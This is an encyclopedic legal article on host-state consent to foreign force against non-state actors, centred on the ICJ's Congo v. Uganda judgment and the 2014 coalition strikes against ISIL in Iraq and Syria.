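# Host-state consent to foreign military action against private actors on its territory

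## The legal effect of consent

A government that cannot defeat an armed group on its own territory sometimes asks another state to bomb the group. International lawyers call the government's agreement consent, and they call the practice intervention by invitation or military assistance on request. The state whose territory is bombed is the host state, and the state that carries out the bombing is the intervening state. Private actors, which lawyers call non-state actors, include insurgents, terrorists, gangs and companies, provided they are not organs of any state. France invoked consent when it sent troops to Mali, as did the United States and its allies for their campaign in Iraq against the armed group Islamic State in Iraq and the Levant (ISIL). *Use of Force* (2022), an interim report by a committee of the International Law Association, includes both operations among its recent examples.

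A foreign air raid without the host state's permission overrides that state's right to decide which foreign forces may enter its territory. In law, the raid is force against the state even if every bomb lands on a rebel camp. A host that gives permission is exercising the same right. Its own air force could lawfully attack the group, and it has asked another state's to help. Kritsiotis, Corten and Fox (2023), in *Invitations to Intervene after the Cold War*, set out this reasoning but warn that few scholars believe it accurately describes current law. Invitations are easy to fabricate, and a government tends to need one when its citizens are most divided about whether it should govern.

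### Why the UN Charter does not list consent

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter of 1945 forbids member states to threaten or use force in their international relations "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state", or in any other way that conflicts with the purposes of the United Nations. The same rule exists in customary law, the unwritten law that arises from what states do and accept as binding, so it also covers states outside the organization. "Force" here means armed or physical force. Some delegates at the drafting of the Charter wanted to include economic pressure, but the others refused.

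The Charter's ban on force has two exceptions. The Security Council may take or authorize military action under Chapter VII, and a state may defend itself or another state against an armed attack under Article 51. Both are hard to use against a private actor abroad. The Council might not act, and a state that claims self-defence inside a country that has not agreed usually has to rely on the disputed doctrine that allows force when the host is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the group itself. If the host consents, the intervening state does not need to rely on that doctrine.

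Consent is not part of either exception to the ban on force. The International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018) calls it "not a true exception", because a state that strikes with the host's agreement is not using force against the host. The report relies here on the ban's reference to territorial integrity and political independence, which is slightly awkward because elsewhere it refuses to let those words narrow the ban. Governments have argued, for instance, that a bombing campaign to stop a massacre is not "against" anyone's territorial integrity. The report answers that the drafters added the phrase to reassure weaker states and meant to leave no loopholes. The two positions can be reconciled because, on the report's reading, foreign force violates territorial integrity whenever the host has not agreed to it, whatever the intervening state hopes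 to achieve.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, has said little more. The passage usually cited is paragraph 246 of its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, in a case that Nicaragua brought over US support for the contras, an armed opposition movement. The judges held that no state may intervene on behalf of an opposition group. They reasoned that the rule against intervention would mean very little if intervention, already "allowable at the request of the government of a State", were also allowed at the request of the opposition.

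Lawyers have relied heavily on that subordinate clause. Nolte (2011), in *Intervention by Invitation*, treats it as an authoritative statement of a general rule, but adds that the rule does not make every invited intervention lawful, because other principles may cancel the effect of the invitation. Kritsiotis and colleagues call the passage "famously cryptic" and point out that the Court had a chance to explain itself in 2005, in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, but again assumed without much analysis that a government's invitation was valid. The *Nicaragua* judges were deciding about rebels and had not been asked to define the limits of a government's power to invite intervention. Paragraph 246 therefore supports a presumption in favour of the inviting government but provides almost no guidance on when that presumption fails.

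### Article 20 and its conditions

The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out articles, with commentary, on what follows when a state breaks its international obligations. The Commission is the UN body of jurists that drafts statements of international law. The articles are not a treaty, but the UN General Assembly took note of them in December 2001, and courts and governments often cite them. Under Article 20, valid consent by one state to "a given act" by another precludes the wrongfulness of that act towards the consenting state, so long as the act "remains within the limits of that consent".

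**Valid consent.** The Commission wrote in its commentary that consent must be freely given and clearly established. Error, fraud, corruption or coercion can invalidate it. The state must have actually agreed, and it is not enough that it would have agreed if asked. Rule 8 of *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024) gives the same test: consent must be "clear, unequivocal, and freely given". A group of mostly Western academics and military lawyers produced the manual, a set of rules with commentary, between 2018 and 2024. They meant it to describe existing law, but it is not binding.

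Cold War history explains the insistence on clear consent. The Soviet Union claimed that it had been invited into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Nolte recounts that a Czechoslovak representative told the Security Council that the troops had crossed the border without the authorities' knowledge, and that the Soviet Union then changed its justification. Soviet forces entered Afghanistan in 1979 at the supposed request of a government whose president died two days after the invasion. Most of the states that objected to these operations denied that the government in question had invited foreign troops, without denying that a government may do so.

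Consent need not take any particular form or be public. The practical difficulty is therefore proving it, as the International Law Association committee observed in 2018, especially when a government publicly denies what it has privately approved. A state can consent before or during the operation. Agreement afterwards is only a waiver, so the host loses its right to complain, but the act was still wrongful when it happened.

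By default, the head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister can consent to foreign military action on the state's behalf. A general or intelligence chief cannot do so without authority from the government, and neither can a minister who has left office. The level of authority required depends on what the foreign state wants to do. In a 1911 arbitration between France and Britain, the tribunal found that France had implicitly consented to the arrest of Savarkar on its soil because a French gendarme had helped the British make it. A gendarme's cooperation may be enough for an arrest, but it would hardly be enough for an air campaign. Nolte concludes from state practice that consent to such a campaign must come from the highest available governmental authority.

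Under Rule 8 of the manual, who can consent for the host state depends mainly on its constitution, but if the Security Council has recognized someone as the government in a binding resolution, that recognition prevails. Constitutions do not always settle the question. The United States based its 1983 invasion of Grenada partly on an invitation from the island's Governor-General, and lawyers have argued since about whether the office carried the power to issue one. They also disagree about how much effective control over its territory a government needs in order to invite intervention, and the war in Yemen made that dispute more pressing.

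Under Rule 9, private actors cannot consent to the use of force on a state's territory, even on land they fully control. A foreign state that fights alongside a rebel group against the government therefore needs Security Council authorization or a valid claim of self-defence. In August 1990, Iraq tried to avoid this requirement by saying that a "Free Provisional Government of Kuwait" had requested its invasion, but the Security Council did not accept this justification.

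Consent covers only the particular conduct the host agreed to, within the limits it set. For example, the Commission notes that permission for another state's commercial aircraft to fly over does not extend to aircraft carrying troops. Permission to station forces for a fixed period expires when the period ends, and the host may withdraw it earlier. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes the use of forces stationed abroad in breach of the conditions on which the host received them.

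Not every breach of a condition has that result. The Commission gave the example of a visiting force that fails to pay rent for its barracks, which is a wrong but does not make the force an army of occupation. According to Graham, the host decides whether a breach of its conditions invalidates its consent. The two views are in tension. A host that declared a trivial breach fatal would in effect be withdrawing its consent. It is free to do that anyway, but it would then have to allow the foreign troops a reasonable time to leave.

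Consent under Article 20 also applies only between the two states concerned. A host can permit an airstrike on an insurgent camp but not on a third country's embassy, because the right to object to an attack on the embassy belongs to that country.

### Two accounts of how consent works

Nearly all lawyers accept that valid consent can make foreign force lawful between the host and the intervening state, but they disagree about how. On one account, the ban on force covers only force used without consent, so invited force never falls under it. On the other, the ban covers invited force too, and consent is a defence to the breach. The first account treats the intervening state like a dinner guest, who has not trespassed and needs no excuse. The second treats it like someone who breaks down a door to put out a fire, who has entered without permission and relies on a justification.

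The distinction matters because most states and writers regard at least the core of the ban as a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*), meaning a rule that states cannot set aside by agreement. A treaty that conflicts with such a norm is void. The Commission applied the same idea to defences. Its articles list six circumstances that can excuse a breach, including consent and self-defence, but under Article 26 none of them can excuse a breach of a peremptory norm. On the defence account, every invited airstrike breaches the ban. If the ban is peremptory, consent cannot excuse that breach, so every invited airstrike since 1945 was unlawful, a conclusion hardly anyone accepts.

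Those who see consent as a defence therefore have to give up one of the premises. Their most promising option is to narrow the peremptory rule. The International Law Association committee noted in 2018 that it is unsettled whether the peremptory rule covers every breach of Article 2(4) or only aggression, the most serious kind. If it covers only aggression, a limited strike at the host's request breaches just the ordinary rule, and consent can excuse it. Kritsiotis and colleagues add that few lawyers accept a peremptory rule broad enough to forbid invited intervention. The drawback of narrowing the rule is that states could then agree to give up their protection against any use of force short of aggression, and someone would have to define where aggression begins. The defence account has serious support from the legal scholar Federica Paddeu, who argued for it in a 2020 article.

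On the other account, force used with consent falls outside the ban, so there is no breach to excuse and the puzzle does not arise. An objector can reply that a weak state could then sign away its protection for good, and the peremptory status of the ban would protect nobody. The Virginia-Georgetown manual places consensual force outside Article 2(4), but it also holds that states cannot, by binding agreement, accept force against their own territorial integrity or political independence. On that view, a government may permit a particular operation but cannot bind itself to accept force after it changes its mind.

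Treaties that promise consent in advance complicate this answer. A 2002 treaty allows French forces to enter Monaco at the Prince's request or with his approval. They may enter without either if a serious and immediate threat to the principality has interrupted the regular working of its public authorities. Turkey relied on a treaty to justify intervention in Cyprus in 1964, and Cyprus replied that Turkey's reading of the treaty was incompatible with Article 2(4). Graham tentatively suggests that such advance consent may need a more specific request before troops move.

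The choice also affects which state bears the burden of proof. The Commission explained in its commentary that a state pleading a defence must establish it, often because only that state knows the relevant facts. If lack of consent is instead an element of the wrong, the complaining state would in principle have to prove it. The burden could decide a case where consent was allegedly given in a private conversation between two officials.

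The first account seems stronger. It fits the text of Article 2(4) and needs no special theory of peremptory norms to reach the result that almost everyone accepts. The drafting history also gives it some support. Nolte reports that when the International Law Commission debated what became Article 20, most members thought that the rules on force themselves would ultimately decide whether a government may invite foreign troops, and that an article on defences could not settle the question alone. But the support is not entirely consistent. The 2018 committee contrasted consent with self-defence, which it described as a violation in principle that the law permits, whereas the Commission had said in 2001 that a state lawfully defending itself is not even potentially in breach. The manual quotes Article 20 and then adds that consent changes the legal character of the force, which comes close to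 using both accounts at once.

### Permission to be there and permission to kill

Host-state consent affects whether an intervening state may use force on the host's territory. A different body of law governs what that state may do to the people there. If a government invites a foreign air force to bomb a camp whose fighters have already surrendered, the aircraft are lawfully in the host's airspace, but killing the fighters is a crime. Conversely, an invading army can respect every rule on targets and prisoners and still have no right to be in the country.

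Consent has limits because a host state cannot hand over a power it does not have. Under Rule 7 of the manual, consent exempts the intervening state from the rules on resort to force, to the extent that the state stays within the limits of the consent and does not use force against a third state's protected interests. Under the second half of the rule, all other obligations still apply, and consent "cannot render lawful conduct that would be unlawful" if the host did it. Graham identifies two sets of these obligations: those that apply on the host's territory and those that bind the intervening state when it acts abroad. An air force may therefore have to obey a human rights treaty that its own government has signed, even if the host has not.

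Those obligations depend on the level of violence. Once fighting between a state and an organized group passes the threshold of armed conflict, the law of armed conflict applies, and the state may target fighters because they are fighters. Below that threshold, law-enforcement rules apply, and a state may kill only as a last resort to protect life. The host's consent does not change whether the threshold has been met. A host that assists in an unlawful strike may be responsible for its own part in it.

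Nolte argues that a government practising genocide has lost the capacity to invite foreign troops at all, because its people's right to self-determination forbids it. On this view, the government's atrocities would invalidate its consent to the troops' entry as well as to their later conduct. The 2018 committee was more cautious. It said that where the requesting government is committing mass abuses amounting to international crimes, consent does not legitimize "the manner of the force used", but it did not address whether consent still permits entry.

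The Institut de droit international, a learned body whose resolutions carry weight with courts, adopted a resolution on military assistance on request at Rhodes in September 2011. It defined such assistance as one state sending armed forces to another at the latter's request. The resolution prohibits assistance that would violate the UN Charter, self-determination or generally accepted human rights standards, and in particular assistance whose object is to support a government against its own population. Human rights standards therefore limit whether a state may send troops, as well as how those troops may act.

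The resolution, however, covers only riots, sporadic violence and acts of terrorism below the threshold of armed conflict. In 1975 the Institut had told outside states not to intervene on either side in civil wars, and according to Kritsiotis and colleagues, its members were by 2011 too divided to say anything about them. Many of the requests that lead to bombing come from governments already in an armed conflict, and for those the Rhodes resolution offers principles at most.

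### The unfinished work of the International Law Association

In 2018 the Association asked its Use of Force committee to fill that gap. In its 2022 draft introduction, the committee called it "uncontested" that consent can be a valid legal basis for cross-border military operations, and confined the effect of consent mainly to the law on resort to force. It included operations ranging from ground invasions to single drone strikes and the pursuit of criminals across a border. It also considered it immaterial whether the host or the foreign government first proposes the operation, provided the host's consent is valid and given beforehand. The committee had published no view on which of the two accounts of consent to adopt. Its outline for the final report listed that question among the topics still to be covered, along with civil wars and requests from governments implicated in atrocities.

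The committee's mandate ran to 2026, and its members met in Vienna that August. The programme in the International Law Association's *The Conference* lists a closed session on 19 August and an open one the next day, under the new label "Military Action with Consent". The new label fits the committee's view that the host state need not be the one to propose the action. The Association's page for the *82nd Biennial International Law Conference Vienna 2026* lists Use of Force among the committees but shows no report or resolution for it. No final report or set of conclusions had been found by early December 2026. The Association plans to publish its full conference report in 2027.

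## Congo and Uganda, 1998: limits and withdrawal of consent

A government that has let foreign troops in may later disagree with them about what it permitted, or want them to leave. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) dealt with both problems in *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda in June 1999 for invading it. Uganda replied that the Congolese government had agreed to its military presence for most of the period in dispute.

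### Kabila's invitation and the war of August 1998

Laurent-Désiré Kabila, a rebel leader, took power in Congo in May 1997 with help from Uganda and Rwanda. Armed groups hostile to Uganda, including the Allied Democratic Forces (ADF), were operating in the east of the country and raiding across the border. Kabila let Ugandan troops pursue them on Congolese soil. Uganda said he had invited its troops because his own army could not control the remote eastern provinces. It sent two battalions in December 1997 and a third in April 1998, for a total of about 2,000 soldiers. On 27 April 1998 the two governments signed a Protocol on Security along the Common Border, agreeing that their armies would cooperate to keep the peace there.

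Relations broke down within three months. Kabila wanted to reduce the influence of his former backers, especially Rwanda, whose officers held senior posts in his army. On 28 July he published a statement ending the Rwandan military presence. He ended it by declaring that the presence of all foreign forces in the country was over, but he did not name Uganda. Part of his army rebelled on 2 August. Ugandan troops captured the town of Beni and its airfield on 7 and 8 August, Bunia on 13 August and Watsa later that month. By 1 September they had reached Kisangani, far from the border. The last Ugandan troops left Congo in June 2003.

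Uganda claimed that it had Congo's consent until 11 September 1998, acted in self-defence from then until 10 July 1999, and had renewed consent after that under a ceasefire agreement signed at Lusaka.

### Consent inferred from conduct

According to *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Kateka* (Kateka, 2005), Uganda traced the original permission to oral agreements with Kabila. A state with no judge of its nationality on the Court may choose one for the case, and Uganda chose Kateka. Because there was no written invitation to interpret, the judges looked at how Congo had behaved. Congo had not objected to the Ugandan presence before August 1998. Its pleadings referred to Ugandan operations it had authorized from September 1997 onwards, and in early July 1998 it had allowed Ugandan units to move to Ntabi, where they could fight the ADF more effectively.

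Congo also conceded in the proceedings that its lawful government had consented to the troops' presence, so the ICJ did not have to infer the original permission from silence alone. Congo's silence mattered more in the argument about the protocol. Congo argued that a promise to cooperate along a border does not invite the other state to send its army across it. The ICJ answered that Congo had not objected in the preceding months and had accepted the third battalion after signing, and that this conduct supported reading the protocol as permission for the troops to stay.

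The Court held that the protocol was not the legal basis of the consent, because Kabila had admitted the troops before anyone drafted it. Uganda had argued that Congo could end the arrangement only by formally denouncing the protocol. But if the permission came from an earlier, informal understanding, Congo could withdraw it at any time "without further formalities being necessary". The reasoning is a little untidy, because the Court accepted in one paragraph that Congo would permit the continued presence "by virtue of the Protocol" and denied in the next that the protocol was the source of the permission. The two passages are consistent if the protocol confirmed an existing permission without replacing it.

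### Limits of place and purpose

The Court added that Congo's consent "was not an open-ended consent". Congo had agreed to action against rebels on its eastern border, in particular to stop them from crossing it. Even if that agreement had lasted well beyond July 1998, it would still have been limited to that place and purpose.

The August assaults on Beni, Bunia and Watsa exceeded Congo's consent because Ugandan soldiers were capturing towns and airports instead of pursuing cross-border raiders. All three towns were close to the border, so their location was not the problem. By Uganda's account, it already had battalions in Beni and Butembo with Congo's agreement, but permission to keep troops in a town evidently did not include permission to seize it. The ICJ found the assaults "quite outside any mutual understanding" between the two governments and said that the date on which consent ended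 was irrelevant to actions so far beyond its terms.

The most damaging evidence came from the Ugandan commander, General James Kazini, who had testified to the Porter Commission, a Ugandan inquiry whose report both states accepted. He said that his forces had carried out normal counter-insurgency operations until the battle for Beni, then joined Congolese rebels in a new offensive, "Safe Haven", aimed at "the bandits together with their FAC allies". The FAC was the Congolese government's army, and the government's consent to operations against rebels could hardly have covered attacks on its own soldiers.

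### Withdrawal by 8 August 1998

Uganda said that Kabila's statement of 28 July concerned only the Rwandans. Congo said that its last sentence covered everyone, and that Kabila had not mentioned the Ugandans because they were few and he did not regard them as enemies. The Court found the text ambiguous and did not choose between the readings. At a summit in Victoria Falls on 7 and 8 August, Congo accused Uganda and Rwanda of invading it. The Court held that, whatever Kabila had meant in July, Congo had withdrawn its consent by 8 August 1998 at the latest.

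Kateka called this date rather arbitrary. He listed others the Court might have chosen, including 13 August, when Congo's ambassador to the United Nations told a press conference that Uganda had invaded, and 11 September, when the Ugandan high command set out its reasons for staying. In his view, Congolese leaders were complaining about the situation and did not mean to end the arrangement. That is plausible for the July statement but much less so for the summit, because a government that accuses a foreign army of invasion is denying that it consents to what the army is doing. The exact date made little difference to the result, since the attack on Beni began a day before the one the Court chose and was outside the consent in any case.

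Without consent, Uganda had to rely on self-defence, and the ICJ rejected that argument too. Uganda did not claim that Congo's army had attacked it, and the evidence did not show that Congo was responsible for the ADF's attacks. The Court declined to decide whether a state may ever use force in self-defence against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. An intervening state that loses the host's consent may therefore have only a disputed justification for using force.

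Uganda also could not object to Kabila's choice of new allies. It alleged that Sudan had flown insurgents into Congo to fight alongside Kabila's troops. The Court found no proof of this, but said that Congo would have been entitled to accept such help and that inviting it could not by itself have given Uganda a right to use force. Kateka thought this strange, since some of those insurgents belonged to a group that had terrorized northern Uganda for years.

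### The Lusaka timetable

Congo, Uganda and four other African states signed the Lusaka Agreement on 10 July 1999. It required all foreign forces to leave Congo within 180 days and to remain in their recorded positions until then. Uganda argued that Congo had thereby consented to its presence for at least those 180 days, and for longer if the steps required before withdrawal were delayed.

The ICJ disagreed. It described the agreement as a "modus operandi", or working arrangement, that started from the fact that Ugandan troops already held large areas of the country. Congo had agreed to an orderly process for removing them but had not accepted that their presence was lawful, either before the agreement or during the withdrawal. Two further plans in 2000 changed the schedule but not the troops' legal status. The UN Security Council took a similar approach in June 2000, when it said that Uganda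 and Rwanda had violated Congo's sovereignty and told them to leave on the agreed timetable.

The Court recognized one exception. In an agreement signed at Luanda in September 2002, Congo authorized Ugandan troops to remain on the slopes of Mount Ruwenzori until the two states had set up joint security arrangements. Congo had therefore consented to the troops' presence in a particular place for a particular reason, rather than only agreeing to a schedule for their withdrawal.

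Judge Parra-Aranguren, who was in the majority, disagreed with the Court about the withdrawal timetable. In *Separate opinion of Judge Parra-Aranguren* (2005), he agreed that Uganda had used force unlawfully until the day of the Lusaka Agreement, but argued that its presence was lawful after that. He wrote that the majority's view put Uganda in "an impossible legal situation", because its troops were in Congo unlawfully if it followed the timetable, and it broke the agreement if it pulled them out early.

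An army that has promised to stay where it is does face this dilemma. But his solution would let an invader gain a right to remain by signing a schedule for its own departure, which would give an invaded state a reason to refuse a ceasefire. The Court could have taken a middle course by holding that Congo had given up any complaint about troops who merely waited in their recorded positions, without treating the invasion itself as lawful. Instead, it counted the whole period up to June 2003 against Uganda.

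### Consequences of going too far or staying too long

Under Article 20 of the articles on state responsibility, consent excuses only what the host agreed to. The International Law Association committee applied that principle to three situations in 2018. An intervening state that uses force beyond the agreed scope may violate the ban on force even though the host invited it. A state that keeps its troops in place after the host withdraws consent breaks international law, and if those troops fight or forcibly resist the host, they may also be using force unlawfully. Troops who stay inside bases the host had agreed to may violate its sovereignty, and the host may respond with measures short of force, but their presence is not necessarily a use of force, especially during talks about their departure. Uganda could not have benefited from this distinction, because its troops were holding towns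 they had captured.

Article 3(e) of the General Assembly's 1974 Definition of Aggression is stricter on its face. It lists as aggression both breaches of the host's conditions and any extension of the troops' stay after the agreement has ended. That wording would cover troops who remained in their barracks for a week after the agreement ended. But the Assembly wrote the definition as guidance for the Security Council, which may decide that a particular breach is not aggression. Lawyers still disagree about how much the article covers. When Russian troops moved out of their agreed bases at Sevastopol in 2014, some debated whether this breached Article 3(e), since nobody had fired a shot.

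The definition also matters for individual leaders, because the Statute of the International Criminal Court draws heavily on it to define the crime of aggression. But the Statute also requires the act to be a manifest violation of the UN Charter by its character, gravity and scale, and a short overstay would be unlikely to qualify.

In the Congo case, the ICJ found that the magnitude and duration of Uganda's military intervention made it a "grave violation" of the ban on force, but it made no finding of aggression. Judges Elaraby and Simma criticized their colleagues for avoiding the word.

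The compensation took another sixteen years. In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2022), the ICJ ordered Uganda to pay $325 million in reparations. Congo had initially demanded $11 billion, according to DW's *ICJ orders Uganda to pay $325 million in reparations to DRC* (2022). The Panafrican News Agency reported that the award comprised $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for damage to property and $60 million for natural resources. The $225 million covers deaths, rape, the recruitment of child soldiers and the displacement of civilians, according to UN Geneva's *UN's top court orders Uganda to pay $325 million to DR Congo* (2022). The Court set five yearly instalments of $65 million, the last due on 1 September 2026, as Ventura notes in *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*.

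The three sums add up to the whole award, so Uganda owed nothing extra for the unlawful presence itself. A state that overstayed without hurting anyone or taking anything would probably owe far less, although its conduct would still be unlawful.

### How an intervening state can know where it stands

Under the judgment, a host state's conduct can help to show that it consented, and the host can withdraw consent without formal notice. The legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell has pointed out that on the Court's approach even indirect signals can be enough for withdrawal. This disadvantages the intervening state, which might continue patrols that it honestly believes the host still wants and learn years later that they were unlawful.

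One reply is that the objection relies too heavily on silence as evidence. Perisic (2019), in an article also called *Intervention by Invitation*, uses a distinction that Roberto Ago drew for the International Law Commission in 1979. Tacit consent, which a state actually gives through its behaviour, is valid if the evidence for it is clear, but presumed consent, a guess that the state would have agreed, is invalid. Congo's consent was real, since it knew about the Ugandan operations and authorized some of them. Perisic concedes that the two kinds of consent are hard to tell apart in practice, because observers have read a host's silence sometimes as toleration and sometimes as refusal. The scholar Karine Bannelier-Christakis has warned that reading silence as consent to force could "lead to chaos".

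Another reply is that consent should be public. O'Connell favours this because an intervening state would struggle to prove a secret agreement in court. Max Byrne objects that no rule of international law requires publicity. Perisic agrees, but still recommends express and preferably public consent because it is the easiest kind to prove. Publicity helps to show that consent was given, but is less useful for showing when it ended, since Kabila's statement of July 1998 was public and the judges still could not say whether it covered Uganda.

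The better view is that a foreign army needs the host's continuing permission, so the army's government should bear the risk of any doubt about consent and should ask the host to clarify. This rule is less harsh because the host should allow a reasonable time for departure, although Graham adds that the host may impose reasonable conditions during that time and need not explain why it withdrew consent. If the host's signal is ambiguous, the foreign state can use the time to suspend its operations and seek clarification. Uganda attacked Beni ten days after Kabila's statement was published.

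The Court did not have to decide whether Uganda would have acted lawfully if it had only continued its agreed operations against the ADF during those ten days, and it left the question open by saying that consent ended "at the latest" on 8 August. The same uncertainty can arise when a host state's leaders call for foreign troops to leave without formally telling them to, as later happened with US troops in Iraq.

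## Iraq, 2014: an open request

In June 2014 ISIL captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, and pushed south towards Baghdad. The Iraqi government asked for foreign help in two letters to the United Nations, which the UN published. The second letter is about as clear as consent to air strikes can be, because Iraq's foreign minister made the request in writing and named both the state that would lead the strikes and the group they would target. By the time of that letter, American aircraft had been bombing ISIL in Iraq for six weeks.

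### Two letters to the United Nations

Hoshyar Zebari, then foreign minister, signed the first letter, *Letter dated 25 June 2014 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (Alhakim, 2014). Mohamad Ali Alhakim, the ambassador, forwarded both letters. Zebari described mass executions, foreign fighters crossing from Syria and more than 300 suicide bombings in a year. He asked member states for "military training, advanced technology and the weapons required". He did not ask for air strikes, so the letter alone left Iraq's consent to bombing ISIL uncertain. He also wanted any help to respect Iraq's sovereignty and constitution, and to follow agreements that the government had approved through its constitutional institutions.

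His successor, Ibrahim al-Ja'fari, went much further in *Letter dated 20 September 2014 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (Alhakim, 2014). He wrote that Iraq had asked the United States to lead an international campaign against ISIL's bases, "with our express consent".

The last four words could mean that Al-Ja'fari was consenting to the whole campaign, or that each strike would need Iraq's express agreement. Other passages give the second reading some support, since he insisted on Iraq's "ability to take decisions independently" and wrote of air cover "in coordination with the Iraqi armed forces". The most natural reading is that Iraq approved the whole campaign and expected the two militaries to coordinate individual strikes.

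Twenty-six states had met in Paris on 15 September and promised Iraq military help. Al-Ja'fari also welcomed their commitment to respect Iraq's sovereignty and keep civilians safe while providing that help, "ensuring that populated areas are not struck". Because he was describing their promises, it is debatable whether he made these points conditions of Iraq's consent. If he did, the condition about populated areas did not last. In 2016 and 2017 coalition aircraft bombed ISIL inside Mosul in support of Iraqi troops, who often requested the strikes. One such strike, in March 2017, killed more than 100 civilians. A host state may relax limits it set for its own benefit, and Iraq evidently relaxed this one by requesting the strikes, but it could not relax the rules of the law of armed conflict that protect civilians.

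Iraq was fighting a large insurgency when it made these requests, and some lawyers doubt that a government may invite foreign force into a civil war. Few states raised that objection to the strikes inside Iraq.

### Strikes before the second letter

American air strikes began on 8 August 2014. Their legality depends on what Iraq had agreed to by then, because consent given later does not make an earlier strike lawful.

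There is good evidence that Iraq had agreed to American military action, although most of it lies outside the two letters. Zebari said publicly on 18 June that Iraq had asked for American air strikes. On 7 August President Obama announced operations to help members of the Yazidi minority trapped on Mount Sinjar, citing "a request from the Iraqi government" (The White House, *President Obama Makes a Statement on the Crisis in Iraq*, 2014), but he said strikes near the city of Erbil were to protect American diplomats and military advisers. In September al-Ja'fari thanked the United States for assistance it was already providing "in response to Iraq's specific requests". The evidence of consent is weakest for the Erbil strikes, but Iraq knew about them and did not protest.

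Obama's reports to Congress became more explicit about Iraq's request over the following weeks. The War Powers Resolution, a US law, requires the president to notify Congress after sending forces into hostilities. In his first report on the strikes, *Letter from the President* (Obama, 2014), dated 8 August, Obama wrote that the United States was acting "in coordination with the Iraqi government". He used the same phrase on 17 August in a second *Letter from the President* (Obama, 2014), about strikes to help Iraqi forces retake the Mosul Dam. On 1 September, he described strikes around the besieged town of Amirli as "in coordination with and at the request of the Iraqi government". *Report 20140901A*, an entry in an online database of these reports, classes his claimed legal basis as the consent of the territorial state and notes that he did not claim self-defence.

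The two phrases differ in law because a request implies agreement, whereas a state can coordinate with a foreign air force merely to keep its own aircraft out of the way. A White House statement shows that Iraq had consented before the end of August. On the day of the Mosul Dam report, the spokesperson Caitlin Hayden said in *White House Press Release* (Hayden, 2014) that the operations were "in coordination with and at the request of" Iraq. The change in the reports was therefore probably a matter of drafting. Obama was writing to Congress about his powers under American law and did not have to set out Iraq's position in full.

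By 23 September 2014, President Obama was reporting a "systematic campaign of airstrikes" in both Iraq and Syria, all of it described in that day's *Letter from the President* (Obama, 2014) as taking place at Iraq's request. Iraq's request was a sufficient legal basis only for the strikes in Iraq.

### Why Iraq could not consent for Syria

A government can waive only its own state's rights. Iraq could consent to American airstrikes on its own territory, but only Syria could consent to strikes in Syria, and its government had not done so. Syria's foreign minister had said in August 2014 that strikes without his government's cooperation would be aggression.

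Al-Ja'fari did not name Syria in his letter. He wrote that ISIL had a safe haven "outside Iraq's borders" and, in the next paragraph, that "for these reasons" Iraq had requested strikes. In June, Zebari had identified eastern Syria as the source of ISIL's attacks, so the meaning was fairly plain. Samantha Power, the US ambassador to the UN, wrote explicitly in *Letter dated 23 September 2014 from the Permanent Representative* (2014) that Iraq had asked the United States to lead strikes on ISIL strongholds "in Syria".

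Power relied on collective self-defence, meaning the defence of another state under Article 51. She did not argue that Iraq's request amounted to permission to enter Syria. In its *Nicaragua* judgment, the ICJ required the victim of an attack to ask for such help. The Iraqi letter therefore provided both consent to force on Iraqi territory and the request that the United States needed before it could defend Iraq by striking ISIL in Syria.

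A victim state's request for help is not enough to justify bombing a third state's territory. Power argued that a state may defend itself or others when the government of the country where the threat is located is "unwilling or unable" to prevent attacks from its territory. She added that Syria "cannot and will not" confront the safe havens effectively. She also reported strikes in Syria on the Khorasan Group, al-Qaida members who she said threatened the United States and its partners. Iraq's request did not mention that group, and she did not cite the request to justify those strikes.

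### The unwilling or unable doctrine

Supporters of the doctrine begin with Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" and does not require the attacker to be a state. Self-defence permits only necessary force, so if the host state is willing and able to stop the armed group, the victim state has no need to act on the host's territory. If the host is unwilling or unable, the victim must either accept further attacks or strike the group itself. Supporters conclude that the victim may then use force without the host's consent, but only against the group and only as far as the threat requires.

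The legal scholar Ashley Deeks traced the idea to the law of neutrality, under which a neutral state must stop warring parties from using its territory. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, follows that account and gives examples of states using the argument, openly or by implication. South Africa used it over Zambia in 1980, Israel over Lebanon in 1981, and Turkey in 1996, when Iraq protested about Turkish operations against militants in northern Iraq. Iraq, then the host state, was objecting to the argument 18 years before it asked for help against attacks from Syria.

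Opponents of the doctrine usually reply that self-defence covers only attacks by a state or attributable to one. The ICJ came close to that position in a 2004 advisory opinion, but left the question open in the Congo case a year later. Opponents also object that the victim state judges for itself whether the host state has failed, and that the host state may be bombed despite having done nothing wrong.

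Terranova is most concerned about poor states. Writers on the doctrine count a lack of resources as evidence of inability, so the weaker a state is, the more easily others can justify entering it. She expects the problem to grow if armed groups acquire weapons that use artificial intelligence, because few poor states could stop them. She would prefer to drop the word "unable" and allow force only where the host is unwilling. This would protect a weak government doing its best, but it would leave a state under attack with no remedy of its own when the host has lost the territory where the attackers are based, which was roughly Iraq's situation in 2014.

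States remain divided over the doctrine. In letters about Syria in 2015, Canada, Australia and Turkey used its language, as the United States had. Germany and Belgium argued more narrowly that Syria's government had lost effective control of the areas ISIL held. The United Kingdom avoided the doctrine's language. Its ambassador, Mark Lyall Grant, wrote in *Identical letters dated 25 November 2014 from the Permanent Representative* (2014) that his country was supporting the collective self-defence of Iraq, and cited al-Ja'fari's request.

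Syria rejected the doctrine, and Brazil and Mexico have objected to it at the UN. Russia insisted in 2014 that strikes in Syria needed either Syria's consent or the Security Council's approval, although in 2002 it had threatened to use force in Georgia on grounds similar to the doctrine. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 states, has opposed rewriting or reinterpreting Article 51 but has not named the doctrine in doing so. Support is growing but comes mainly from the United States and its allies, which is too narrow a base to show that the doctrine is settled law.

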